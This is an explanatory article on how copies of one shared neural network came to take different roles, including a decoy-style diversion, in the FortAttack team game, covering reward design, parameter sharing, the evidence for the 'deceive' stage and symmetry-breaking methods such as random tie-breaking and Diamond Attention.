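# Emergent deception and role differentiation among identical learning agents in competitive team games

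## Learning agents, shared policies and team games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task through trial, error and a numerical score. When several copies of such a program play as a team, they sometimes divide into roles that nobody assigned. A role here is a lasting pattern of behaviour that sets one player apart from its teammates and helps the team. The clearest case comes from *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams* (Deka and Sycara, 2020), which introduces FortAttack, a small simulated game where one learning team attacks a fort and another guards it with lasers. Late in training, most of the attackers press forward on the right while one holds back on the left. The guards turn and fire to the right, and the attacker on the left reaches the fort, which is enough for its team to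 win.

All the attackers ran copies of the same neural network, and none was rewarded specifically for creating diversions. How remarkable their diversions are depends on what such a network learns from and what the copies share.

### Learning from reward

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. At each time step it receives an observation (in the fort game, the positions, orientations and velocities of all the players), takes an action such as moving or turning, and then receives a reward. The reward is a single number computed from what has just happened, using a rule the designers wrote. The agent's policy is the rule that maps an observation to a probability for each possible action. In the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and the adjustable numbers inside it, called weights, determine those probabilities. An episode is one game from start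 to finish.

Training aims at the return, the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

In this formula $r_{t+k}$ is the reward that arrives $k$ steps after time $t$, $T$ is the number of steps that remain, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.95. An agent that rushes and gets through one time in ten, after five steps, has an expected return of about 0.8. An agent that waits and gets through every time, after twenty steps, has an expected return of about 3.6. Waiting has the larger return with these numbers, so training will favour it if the agents ever try it, even if they have nothing resembling patience.

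Deka and Sycara trained both teams with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. In this type of training, the agents repeatedly play episodes with the current policy, the program records their actions and the returns that followed, and an update shifts the policy's weights slightly. The update raises the probability of actions that led to high returns and lowers the probability of those that led to low ones, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy. It also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the usual return from a situation, so that an action becomes more likely if it turned out better than usual and less likely if it turned out worse.

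No step in the training loop specifies a strategy. In the simplest version of the method, every action in an episode, useless or decisive, receives credit in proportion to the return of the whole episode, and only averaging over many episodes separates the useful actions from the rest. Training also works only on behaviour that has already occurred. Because a policy assigns probabilities to actions, agents occasionally do something unusual, and an update can make that behaviour common if it led to a high return. An attacker, for example, must have hung back more or less by accident before training could make this a habit.

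### Several learners at once

A single agent learning to balance a pole trains in an environment that behaves the same way throughout training. When several agents learn in the same game, each agent's environment changes as the others learn. For any one attacker, that environment includes its teammates and the guards, because their actions affect the results of its own. A run at the fort's left side earns a high return while the guards bunch in the middle, but a low one a few thousand episodes later, once they have learned to spread out, even though the rules of the game have not changed.

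Researchers call this non-stationarity. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it makes independently learning agents lose the mathematical guarantees of convergence that a lone learner can have. In a team game, how good a policy is depends on its opponents and teammates.

The usual formal model is the stochastic game, which consists of a set of states, a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state once all the agents have acted, and a reward function for each agent. If agents see only part of the state, each also has an observation function. A competitive team game is a stochastic game in which the agents are divided into two or more teams and a win for one team is a loss for another. Deka and Sycara call such games "mixed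 cooperative-competitive". The definition does not specify how rewards are assigned within a team. Members may all receive one common reward, or each may be rewarded for its own actions, in which case a team can win while some of its members receive low rewards.

Much of the theory of multi-agent learning deals with a simpler case, in which all agents share one reward and face no learning opponent. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) covers this case in detail. Its concepts carry over to the fort, but its results should be applied there with care, because each team faces another team that is also learning.

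### One network, many players

Parameter sharing means training one set of network weights on the experience of all teammates, each of which acts using a copy. Terry and colleagues trace the idea to work by Tan in 1993, and its use with deep neural networks to two groups in 2017. Its main advantage is faster learning, because five agents that share a network produce five times as much experience per episode for training the same weights. In the fort game, the guards share one network and the attackers share another, and the number of weights does not depend on the number of players. A team can therefore keep playing after losing members during an episode, and any remaining member can take over any role. Deka and Sycara needed one to two days of training on a laptop.

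Terry and colleagues report a common assumption that parameter sharing can only work for agents that behave identically. The standard way to let agents behave differently has been to add a label, such as a player number, to each agent's observation.

Teammates that share weights still act as separate players. The usual arrangement is called centralized training with decentralized execution. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the learning algorithm may use information from all agents during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. Amato calls this the most common approach in multi-agent learning, notes that nobody seems to have defined it formally, and counts parameter sharing as one form of it.

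The alternative is a central controller that picks everyone's action at once. With seven actions and five players, it would have to choose among 7⁵, or 16,807, combinations at every step, and each further player multiplies that number by seven. Designers mostly avoid central control for this reason, but they lose the ability to issue a joint plan, such as "four to the right, one to the left", as a single decision. Separate copies each draw their own action without seeing what the others have drawn, so any coordination has to come through what they observe. In the fort game every player sees every other, so the attackers decide separately but with much the same information.

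### Three senses of "identical"

Writers on this subject call agents identical, or homogeneous, and may mean any of three things by it.

Agents can have the same body, meaning the same sensors, available actions, speed and strength, as two drones of one model do. They can also be under the same reward rule. For example, two attackers are under one rule if each would earn a bonus for reaching the fort, even if only one gets there and receives it. Finally, agents can have the same weights, as when an engineer loads one trained network onto both drones.

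Agents can easily differ in body, reward or policy separately, and Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) give an example of each in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*. A heavy robot and a light one can run the same network for the same reward and differ only in their bodies. In a search-and-rescue team, one robot may be tasked with clearing debris while others of the same build search, so their reward rules differ. Two drones of the same build can monitor a site with the same objective but different policies, with one surveying from a distance and sending the other to places that need a closer look.

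Formal definitions tend to cover some of this ground and leave out the rest. Terry and colleagues call the agents of a game homogeneous if one could reorder them without changing how the game behaves. That requires the same actions, the same possible observations, the same reward functions, and a transition function that is indifferent to who is who. Body and reward rule are both in the definition, and weights are not. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cut more finely and distinguish five ways in which agents may differ:

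- what they observe of the same overall state
- how the world acts on them
- how they act on the world
- what their reward function pays for
- what their policy does with a given observation

The first three divide up what is loosely called the body. The last is close to "same weights" but not identical, since two networks with different weights may compute the same function.

The attackers in the fort game have the same abilities, the same reward scheme and a shared network, so differences in these can't explain why one attacker plays a separate part in the attack.

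### Different networks and different behaviour

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) distinguishes neural heterogeneity, in which agents have different neural networks, from behavioural heterogeneity, in which they act differently. Either can occur without the other.

Agents with different networks can behave the same way, which is neural heterogeneity without behavioural heterogeneity. Amir and colleagues trained teams with separate networks on a task in which the team scores only if all its members go to the same goal. These teams had to learn uniform behaviour with several sets of weights, and they learned it more slowly than teams with one shared network.

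The opposite combination is the one that matters for the fort, and Bettini and colleagues give a small example of it. Two robots of the same build start at opposite ends of a corridor, each in front of the other's goal. The corridor is wide enough for only one robot, except at two recesses in the middle, so one has to pull aside to let the other pass. Both robots run the same network, which learned in simulation to have one give way and the other go through, depending on their relative positions and velocities. The shared network needed about 300 rounds of training to do this reliably, while a pair with separate networks needed about 20.

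Papers use "heterogeneous" in different senses, which can mislead a reader who moves between them. Bettini and colleagues reserve "behaviourally heterogeneous" for agents that would respond differently to the same input. The corridor robots are homogeneous by that standard, and their difference is only apparent. Amir and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, look at what the agents do, and the same robots are heterogeneous by that standard. The narrow sense helps an engineer decide whether to train one network or several. The wider sense is better for the fort. Every attacker there would choose with the same probabilities if put in the same position with the same view, so the narrow sense would leave no role differentiation to discuss.

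### What "emergent" means

Behaviour is emergent if it arises in training without a reward, label or instruction specifically for it. Deka and Sycara claim only this about their attackers' division of labour, which they say appeared "without explicitly being encouraged to do so".

Behaviour can be emergent even when the game's rewards and other design choices encourage it. The split raised the attackers' chances of reaching the fort, which the game rewarded. The game also gives shaping rewards, which speed up learning by rewarding intermediate steps, such as each move towards the fort, and choices of this kind influence which strategies training finds. The split still counts as emergent because the designers did not reward an attacker for drawing fire or mark one of them as the decoy. Had they done either, the same movements would have been a designed diversion. A bare player number is a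 borderline case. It makes teammates distinguishable and so makes a split easier to learn, but it does not specify what any of them should do, so a division of labour that grew out of it would still count as emergent.

The fort scene does not show why copies of one network ended up on different sides of the field doing different things, though something must have distinguished them. It also leaves unexplained why training favoured this split over a rush by every attacker, even though the attackers on the right drew the guards' fire and the one on the left reached the fort. Deka and Sycara's name for the strategy, "Deceive", is understandable, but the guards faced several real attackers on the right, any of whom could have won the game by getting through, so shooting at them was hardly a mistake in itself. Whether anyone was deceived depends on what deception requires, and on whether a policy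 shaped only by its returns in training can meet that requirement.

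## The fort experiment in which a diversion emerged

Deka and Sycara built FortAttack to study whether teammates that share all their weights would learn to behave differently. Sharing weights keeps teammates interchangeable, which is useful when robots break down or players die, but many tasks also need teammates to do different things.

### The rules

The main results come from games of five guards against five attackers on a flat, rectangular field. The fort is a semicircle in the middle of the top edge. At the start of each episode, the program places the guards at random near the fort and the attackers at random near the bottom. The guards win if they kill every attacker or if time runs out before any attacker reaches the fort. The attackers win as soon as one of them reaches it, no matter how many have died.

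*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2021) gives the dimensions of the field, which Deka and Sycara do not. Rahman and colleagues used the game to train a guard that has to work with unfamiliar teammates. Their field is 1.6 units wide and 2 units high, the fort has a radius of 0.3, and an episode lasts at most 200 time steps. The attackers start in the bottom tenth of the field and the guards in the top tenth, so an attacker has to travel at least 1.5 units to reach the fort. The fort takes up 0.6 units of the top edge, with 0.5 units of open ground on either side, so attackers can approach it from the sides as well as from the front.

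Every agent carries a laser that can kill an opponent inside its beam. The beam covers a triangle in front of the agent, so a guard facing right has to turn before it can hit an attacker on the left. Deka and Sycara list seven actions: accelerating left, right, up or down, rotating clockwise or anticlockwise by a fixed angle, and doing nothing. They omit shooting, though the agents clearly shoot. Dodampegama and Sridharan, who ran the game with the released networks, include shooting as an eighth action in *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022).

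An agent takes one action per time step, so a guard can't fire and turn in the same step. This makes a diversion possible, because a guard firing to the right needs several steps to turn back, and an attacker on the left can use those steps to advance.

Because the field is small, Deka and Sycara simplified the game by letting every agent see all the others. Every guard can therefore see the lone attacker on the left throughout, so the diversion does not involve hiding.

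### What the agents receive rewards for

Deka and Sycara describe the rewards only by sign and rough size. Their list has nine events:

| Event | Reward to guards | Reward to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A guard leaves the fort | Negative for that guard | None |
| 2. A guard returns to the fort | Positive for that guard | None |
| 3. An attacker moves closer to the fort | None | Small positive for that attacker |
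| 4. An attacker moves away from the fort | None | Small negative for that attacker |
| 5. A guard hits an attacker with its laser | Positive for the shooter | Negative for the attacker it hits |
| 6. An attacker hits a guard with its laser | Negative for the guard it hits | Positive for the shooter |
| 7. An agent fires and hits no opponent | Low negative for the shooter | Low negative for the shooter, but larger than for a guard |
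| 8. The last attackers die | High positive for every living guard | High negative for the attacker or attackers just killed |
| 9. An attacker reaches the fort | High negative for every living guard | High positive for that attacker |

The first four are shaping rewards, which keep the guards near the fort and draw the attackers towards it. The guards win if they hold out until time runs out, but the list has no reward for this, so all they gain is avoiding the penalty for losing the fort. Rahman and colleagues wrote their own reward rule, which gave their guard 10 points for holding out.

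Deka and Sycara say that each agent's reward combines its own performance with its team's. This is true of the guards, since all surviving guards share in the final result. But the large reward for reaching the fort goes only to the attacker that gets there, not to teammates that drew fire for it.

Deka and Sycara penalized attackers more than guards for wasted shots because they found that the attackers always won without this difference. They add that real attackers would want to sneak in and would avoid shooting often, since shooting reveals where they are. The unequal penalty probably influenced which strategies appeared, because guards can fire almost constantly with little penalty, while attackers have a reason to slip past the guards instead of fighting them.

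### From positions to actions

The policy is a graph neural network, which treats each agent as a node and combines information along the links between nodes. Here, every agent is linked to every other. The network consists of four smaller networks, $f_a$, $f_b$, $f_c$ and $f_d$, and all members of a team use the same four.

Take one guard, agent 1. Its state $X_1$ consists of its position, orientation and velocity, and $Y_j$ is the same information about attacker $j$. The network converts each state into an embedding, a list of numbers that later steps can compare and combine:

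$$h_1 = f_a(X_1), \qquad o_j = f_b(Y_j)$$

It then works out how much each attacker should count in the guard's decision. It multiplies the guard's embedding by the attacker's, number by number, adds up the products (the dot product, written with angle brackets) and divides by the length of the embedding, $d_1$. A further formula turns the resulting scores into attention weights, which are all positive and add up to 1:

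$$s_{1j} = \frac{1}{d_1}\langle h_1, o_j\rangle, \qquad \psi_{1j} = \frac{\exp(s_{1j})}{\sum_{m}\exp(s_{1m})}$$

If all five attackers have the same score, each has a weight of 0.2. If one attacker scores 2 and the other four score 0, its weight is about 0.65 and the others have about 0.09 each. The weights always sum to 1, so more weight on one attacker leaves less for the rest.

The network uses these weights to average the attackers' embeddings into a single summary of the opposing team, and joins this to the guard's own embedding:

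$$e_1 = \sum_j \psi_{1j}\, o_j, \qquad H_1^0 = [\,h_1,\; e_1\,]$$

The guard's teammates enter in much the same way. The network compares the guard's vector $H_1^k$ with the vector $H_i^k$ of each teammate $i$, again by dot product, and turns the scores into a new set of weights $\phi_{1i}$ that add up to 1 over the teammates. It then averages the teammates' vectors and passes the result through $f_c$:

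$$H_1^{k+1} = f_c\Big(\sum_{i \neq 1} \phi_{1i}\, H_i^k\Big)$$

This step can run several times, with $k$ counting the rounds. Repetition would help if agents could see only their neighbours, because information could then spread across the team one link at a time. After the last round, $K$, the network $f_d$ converts the guard's vector into a probability for each action, and the guard draws its action at random according to these probabilities:

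$$\pi(\text{action } m \mid \text{everything agent 1 observes}) = \frac{\exp\big(f_d(H_1^K)_m\big)}{\sum_{n}\exp\big(f_d(H_1^K)_n\big)}$$

Anyone rebuilding the network from the paper would have to correct a few of its formulas. Deka and Sycara call the last function a sigmoid, which would score each action separately. Probabilities that add up to 1 require the exponential formula given here. They also write a teammate's starting vector as $f_a(X_i)$ alone, which is too short to compare with $H_1^0$. They say that all agents have symmetric representations, so a teammate's vector presumably includes a summary of the opponents too. The average over teammates also leaves out the agent's own vector, so an attacker whose teammates had all died would have nothing to average and could not respond to what it saw. The rules require a last attacker to play on, so the working code presumably also uses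 the agent's own vector.

The design works for any team size because a weighted average of two vectors has the same length as a weighted average of ten. When an attacker dies, the sum over attackers has one fewer term, and every later step runs as before. A network that took the ten states as one long list would need a fixed number of places and some filler for dead agents. Agarwal, Kumar and Sycara had already used this property in *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams* (2019), which introduced a graph network for cooperative teams that does not depend on the number of agents or the order in which they are listed. Deka and Sycara adopted this approach and added the separate treatment of opponents.

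Because the network's output does not depend on the order of the players, it also cannot distinguish them by number. If two attackers swapped positions, headings and velocities, their action probabilities would swap too.

### Training both teams together

Deka and Sycara trained both teams from scratch, without examples of expert play. In each round of training, the program ran the game for a fixed number of steps with the current policies and then updated the two teams separately with PPO.

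Deka and Sycara's laptop had an i7 processor and a GTX 1060 graphics card and ran one copy of the game at a time. They contrast these modest computing requirements with those of an earlier hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, which needed many millions of episodes.

### Six stages

During training, Deka and Sycara tracked the average reward per agent on each team. The guards' curve is roughly the attackers' curve upside down, and both rise and fall several times. Deka and Sycara looked at how the agents were playing at the peaks and troughs, and describe six stages. Rahman and colleagues explain that this analysis was visual. The stages are therefore descriptions of play at selected moments, when one team was doing unusually well.

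At the start the behaviour is random. Agents wander about and fire in all directions.

The attackers then learn to approach the fort, and the guards respond with the "flash laser" strategy. They stand in front of the fort and fire continuously, killing any attacker that enters the area. Rahman and colleagues note that the guards do this regardless of how the attackers move. The constant fire acts as a permanent barrier, which the guards can sustain because the penalty for their wasted shots is low.

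A barrier stands in front of the fort but leaves the sides open. In the "sneak" stage, the attackers approach from all directions, and some die but one gets in from the side. The deaths may help that attacker get through, but although their routes differ, the attackers all behave in much the same way, each advancing from wherever it is.

The guards respond with "spread and flash". They fire as before, but spread out across the field, and kill the attackers before any can get past.

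In the "deceive" stage, the attackers stop advancing together, and one holds back until the guards are busy with the others. Sneaking relied on attackers approaching from different directions, and the new strategy also has them approach at different times.

In the last stage, "spread smartly", the guards cover a wider region and again kill the attackers before they can get in. According to Rahman and colleagues, the guards then also shoot only to kill, instead of firing continuously. Deka and Sycara separately trained a guard policy against a random mixture of the attackers' strategies, and its average reward rose steadily, without the swings.

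### The diversion, step by step

Deka and Sycara illustrate the deceive stage with a sequence of pictures from one game. Agent 8, one of the attackers on the right, attacks aggressively. Agent 9 is the one that waits on the left and then reaches the fort.

The pictures also show the attention weights of one guard, agent 1. Each of the other agents has a yellow ring around it, and a larger ring means a greater weight. While the attackers are far away, their rings are small and roughly equal, so with five living attackers each weight is about 0.2. As the attack develops, the ring around agent 8 grows. The ring around agent 9 grows only once it is close to the fort, when the guard is too late to stop it.

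This readout fits the idea of a diversion well, because the guard's network gave more weight to an attacker on the right when the attacker on the left was about to become the greater danger. Deka and Sycara go further and write that the guard did not know it "was being deceived by the clever attackers". The rings can't support that claim, because an attention weight measures how much an attacker's state counts in the guard's summary of its opponents, not where the guard aims or what it expects to happen. The weights must also add up to 1, so part of the apparent neglect of agent 9 follows automatically from the increase for agent 8.

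The evidence also comes from only one guard in one game, and Deka and Sycara show the weights as rings, without numbers. They do not say whether the other guards' weights shifted the same way, or how the weights look in games where the guards stop the attacker on the left.

### The checkpoint at which the attackers split

Deka and Sycara (2020) released the networks from five points in training, labelled ep220, ep650, ep1240, ep1600 and ep2520, in *Emergent Multiagent Strategies*, the code repository for the experiment. The five checkpoints match the five stages that follow random play. Their notes on the checkpoints are careless. They describe both ep650 and ep1600 as a "sneaking strategy of attackers", and they credit the spreading and flashing at ep1240 to the attackers, although in the paper the guards spread and flash.

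The order of the list suggests that ep1600 is the deceive stage, and people who have used the networks confirm it. Dodampegama and Sridharan write that at this checkpoint some attackers approach and shoot at the guards while others stay back and wait for a chance to reach the fort. *Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2023) says more directly that some attackers shoot "to distract the guards" while others try to sneak in. Rahman and colleagues also found a "deceive" type among the released attackers, but they do not give its checkpoint number. In that type, most attackers come from one side while one tries to get past the guards on the other.

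These later experiments also report how often each side won, which the original paper does not. Dodampegama and Sridharan were testing a guard they had designed, which reasons with explicit rules and predicts what other agents will do. As a baseline, in 2022 they ran 100 three-against-three games in which every agent used the released networks. At checkpoint 1600, the guards won 7% of the games. Replacing one guard with the new design raised this to 16%.

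Their 2023 experiment covers four checkpoints, but under altered rules. One of the three guards was again their own, and they added a "forest" in which attackers could hide from the other two. In some games their guard could send its teammates messages about hidden attackers. The guards won the following shares of games:

| Checkpoint | Stage | Guard wins without messages | Guard wins with messages |
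|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | Flash laser | 85% | 79% |
| 650 | Sneak | 41% | 42% |
| 1240 | Spread and flash | 43% | 46% |
| 1600 | Deceive | 17% | 18% |

Apart from the replaced guard, the guards and attackers in each row come from the same point in training, so the figures show how the two sides compared at that point. The fall between checkpoints 1240 and 1600 is much too large to be chance in an experiment of 150 games, and it fits the claim that the attackers had gained the advantage. The guards' supposed recovery at checkpoint 1240 barely shows, since a difference of two to four points could easily be chance. The forest may explain why the difference is so small, because spreading out helps less against attackers that most of the guards can't see.

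Neither experiment establishes how the attackers won at checkpoint 1600. Dodampegama and Sridharan wrote in 2022 that the attackers at this checkpoint try to draw the guards out and shoot them. In their version of the game, an episode also ends when all the guards are dead, so the attackers may have won some episodes by shooting every guard, without anyone slipping in from the other side. Counting each kind of win, and checking where the guards were facing when an attacker got through, would show how much of the attackers' success was due to the diversion.

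### Gaps in the evidence

Deka and Sycara give no win rates for any stage of the five-against-five game. They rely on average rewards, which are a poor substitute because an attacker's reward also depends on how far it advanced, how often it missed and whether it was hit. A peak in average reward may therefore not be a peak in victories. They also do not say how often the attackers split up in games at the deceive stage, or whether most of them always go right and one goes left when they do.

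The paper also doesn't report repeated runs. It has one pair of reward curves for the joint training of both teams, and the five checkpoints come from one set of training results. Training depends on random starting weights and random actions, and when both teams are learning, a small early difference can change how the whole contest develops. The experiment therefore shows that a diversion can emerge among copies of one network, but not whether it does so in most runs or in one out of fifty. Rahman and colleagues trained each of their own methods eight times from different random starting points to measure this kind of variation. A similar check would be easy here, because the repository includes the training command and a run takes a day or two on a laptop.

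Deka and Sycara also ran no ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to find out what it contributes. They did not train teams without attention, without the shaping rewards or with a separate network for each attacker. They did try the game without the heavier penalty on attackers' wasted shots, but report only that the attackers always won, not what strategy they used. If those attackers won by shooting their way through, the penalty may be part of the reason a diversion became worthwhile.

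Deka and Sycara published a version of the paper in 2021 in the conference proceedings *Advances in Swarm Intelligence*. Its abstract emphasises competition more as the source of the different behaviours, but its central claim is otherwise the same. The abstract gives no figures for how often the strategies appeared or succeeded.

Deka and Sycara did not test whether the attackers deceived the guards separately from whether the attackers divided. They could have started games from the same positions with the attackers on the right removed or held still, and counted how often the one on the left still got in. They could also have turned the guards to face left at the critical moment to see whether the waiting attacker would stay back. If it advanced anyway, its delay would be a fixed habit that happened to work against these guards, and Deka and Sycara would be wrong to say that it "waits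 for the right moment".

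## How agents with one shared policy come to act differently

Copies of one network that receive the same input choose among their actions with the same probabilities. The attackers in the fort game still took different roles in a single attack, so they must have received different inputs or randomly drawn different actions from those probabilities. Researchers call this process symmetry breaking. A very small game shows how badly identical agents can do when only random draws set them apart.

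### A game that identical copies cannot reliably win

In the XOR game, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", two players each choose one of two actions at the same time, without observing anything beforehand. The game lasts one round. Both players receive a reward of 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they are the same.

Suppose both players run one shared policy, which chooses the first action with probability $p$. Each copy makes its own random draw, so the team succeeds if one player draws the first action and the other draws the second, in either order:

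$$P(\text{success}) = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

The success rate, $2p(1-p)$, is largest at $p = \tfrac12$, where it equals one half. A policy that always chooses the same action never succeeds, and one with $p = 0.9$ succeeds 18% of the time. More training cannot raise the rate above one half. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) states as a theorem that a shared policy cannot learn to play the XOR game optimally.

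Larger teams succeed less often. If three players sharing a policy must independently choose three different actions, there are 3! = 6 ways to succeed, each with probability $p_1 p_2 p_3$. That product is largest when all three probabilities are one third, so the highest possible success rate is 6/27, or about 22%. For $n$ players and $n$ actions, the highest possible rate is $n!/n^n$, which is just under 4% for five players.

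Two separate policies have no such limit. If one player chooses the first action with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the team succeeds with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, which is 1 when $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. Fu and colleagues proved that policy-gradient training can find this solution. The slope of the success rate with respect to $p$ is $1 - 2q$, so raising $p$ helps whenever $q$ is below one half. Once $p$ is above one half, lowering $q$ helps too. A tiny accidental difference between the networks therefore grows until each player takes a different action. With a shared policy, the slope is $2 - 4p$, which pulls $p$ back to one half from either side.

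Something similar would happen in the fort if the attackers had only random draws to coordinate with. Suppose exactly one of the five should hold back, and each decides independently. Their best strategy is for each to hold back with probability one fifth. Exactly one then holds back in 41% of games, all five rush in 33%, and two or more hold back in the other 26%.

### The same problem in networks of computers

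Computer scientists had met this obstacle long before, in networks of machines without names. A common task in such networks is to elect a leader, so that one machine knows it is the leader and the others know they are not. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical machines connected in a ring cannot do this with a deterministic program, one that makes no random choices.

Aspnes's lecture notes *Leader election* give a short proof. All the processors start in the same state, so they all send the same messages in the first round. They therefore all receive the same messages and move to the same new state, and this repeats in every later round. If one ever declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same moment.

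Random numbers let identical processors choose a leader. In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh designed a procedure for a ring in which every processor knows the ring's size. At the start of each round, each of the k remaining processors becomes a candidate with probability 1/k. The processors then pass messages round the ring to count the candidates. If there is one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they go on to the next round, and if there are none, all the remaining processors try again. In a large ring, this takes about 2.44 rounds on average. Aspnes adds that no such method can guarantee a leader by a fixed deadline, because the processors might draw matching numbers every time.

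*Leader Election for Anonymous Asynchronous Agents in Arbitrary Networks* (Dereniowski and Pelc, 2012) studies identical agents that travel through a network with unlabelled junctions. These agents can elect a leader only by exploiting asymmetries in their starting positions. The attackers in the fort are in a similar situation, except that they can see one another from the start and also draw their actions at random.

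### Seeing different things

Agents in different places usually receive different observations, and a shared network can respond differently to each. But these differences help the team only if they contain information about who should do what. Amir and colleagues ran an experiment that separates whether observations differ from whether the differences are informative in this way.

Two agents have to cover two goals. An agent at distance $d_1$ from the first goal and $d_2$ from the second scores $d_2/(d_1+d_2)$ for the first goal. An agent standing on a goal therefore scores 1 for it, while an agent halfway between the goals scores 0.5 for each. A goal's score is the higher of the two agents' scores for it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two goal scores. The team earns 1 per step if the agents stand on different goals and 0.5 if both stand at the midpoint.

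In the basic version, each agent saw the goals' positions relative to itself but could not see its teammate. Agents with shared weights learned to steer to the midpoint between the goals, on almost overlapping paths. Agents with separate networks learned to take one goal each, and at the end of training their teams scored 0.21 higher on average over nine runs.

The agents with shared weights saw the goals from different places, so their observations differed, but nothing in those observations showed which goal the other agent was heading for. A rule such as "go to the nearest goal" works when the agents are nearest to different goals and fails when both are nearest to the same one. The midpoint is a safe compromise for an agent that can't tell which case it is in.

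Amir and colleagues then gave the agents a sensor that measured how close other agents were, and increased its range from 0 to 0.35, with four random starts. The advantage of separate networks shrank as the range grew, because agents with shared weights could sense each other and go to different goals. They report that the advantage disappears when the observations are rich enough.

Four runs are few, though Amir and colleagues regarded the effect as already established and wanted only to show it in their own setting. The experiment also had no opposing team. It still helps explain why agents in the fort game took on different roles despite sharing weights. Every attacker there sees all the others, so it can tell whether it is furthest to the left or whether its teammates are already drawing fire.

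### Giving each agent a label

If the observations do not distinguish the agents, a designer can add a label that does. Terry and colleagues call this agent indication and prove that it lets one network do anything that a set of separate networks could.

The proof attaches the number $i$ to every observation that agent $i$ receives. No two agents can then ever receive the same input, even if they see exactly the same thing. One can therefore define a single policy that looks up the number and applies whichever individual policy belongs to it:

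$$\pi\big(a \mid (\omega, i)\big) = \pi_i(a \mid \omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is what the agent sees and $a$ is an action. In the XOR game, the shared policy could be "choose the first action if your number is 1 and the second if it is 2", which succeeds every time.

Terry and colleagues say that labels allow convergence to optimal policies, but they show only that a suitable shared policy exists. Finding it can be hard because all the agents use the same weights, so an update that improves one agent's behaviour may worsen another's. This problem is known as gradient interference. *HyperMARL* (2024) finds that the usual practice of feeding the label and the observation into the same network makes the interference much worse. It instead uses a second network to generate a separate set of weights for each agent from its label, which keeps the label's influence apart from the observation's.

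Labels also tie behaviour to particular agents. If a network learned that attacker 5 should wait on the left, the team would have a problem whenever attacker 5 died early or started on the far right. Training could teach the network to handle such cases, but the network would have to learn them separately for each label. Deka and Sycara's network takes no label as input, so labels can't account for the roles in the fort.

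### Memory and taking turns

Identical processors with identical histories remember the same things, so memory alone does not break symmetry. Aspnes's proof allows every processor to remember everything that has happened to it. Once some small difference has arisen, however, memory can make it last. In Itai and Rodeh's procedure, for instance, a processor that failed to become a candidate while others succeeded remembers that it is no longer competing.

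The attackers' network has no memory of this kind, since it computes each action from the current state of the game. But an attacker's position and velocity partly serve as memory, because they reflect its earlier actions. If two attackers are on exactly the same spot and each moves left or right with equal probability, they have a one in two chance of separating at each step. The chance that they are still together after five steps is 1/32, or about 3%. Once they separate, their observations differ, and a shared rule such as "whoever is further left keeps going left" keeps them apart. The XOR game allows only one draw, so its players can't use a chance difference to guide later actions.

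Agents can also avoid the problem by choosing in turn. In the XOR game, the second player sees the first player's choice and takes the other action. Fu and colleagues built policies that work this way and showed that they can learn all the optimal solutions of a larger XOR game, whereas separate policies settle on one of them. However, each agent must tell those after it what it has chosen, and a larger team waits longer. Someone must also decide the order, and identical agents with no central controller face the same problem when they try to agree on who goes first.

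### Random numbers that teammates can see

Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, use random numbers to settle the order without making anyone wait. The shared policy for the XOR game already used randomness, but it succeeded only half the time. Each player's draw was private, so the other player could not take it into account. In the new method, the agents draw their numbers and show them to one another before they act.

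Patil and colleagues call their design Diamond Attention. Like the network in the fort game, it uses attention weights. At every time step it works as follows:

1. Each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1, adds it to its observation and broadcasts it to the team.
2. The numbers put the agents in order, with the highest number at the top.
3. Each agent ignores all teammates with lower numbers than its own. The network does this with a mask, which sets the attention weights of those teammates to zero.
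4. Every agent still pays attention to all the tasks, such as places to occupy or enemies to fight.
5. The shared network combines what remains and computes each agent's action probabilities. All the agents do this at the same time.

With three agents, the one at the top sees no teammates, the next sees one and the last sees two. So the network can learn a different response for each place in the order, even though all the agents have the same weights. In the XOR game, it could learn to choose the first action for an agent that sees no teammate and the second for an agent that sees one.

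In principle, the only obstacle to identical players acting differently is the chance that some of them draw the same random bits. Patil and colleagues prove that, for identical players who each have $k$ random bits, the best success rate in an XOR game with as many actions as players equals the chance that all their strings differ. Two players with one bit each can therefore succeed half the time, and five players with ten bits each about 99% of the time.

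In the experiments, ordinary shared policies stayed at the predicted limits, while Diamond Attention solved the small games it had trained on. The table gives success rates for agents that sampled their actions from the policy's probabilities. The Multi-Agent Transformer is an existing method in which agents choose their actions one after another.

| XOR game | Diamond Attention | Diamond Attention without the mask | Multi-Agent Transformer |
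|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, two actions | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Three agents, three actions | 1.0 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Three actions, trained with two agents and tested with three | 0.0 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Patil and colleagues write the limit of 0.22 as 2!/3² instead of 3!/3³, but the two happen to be equal.

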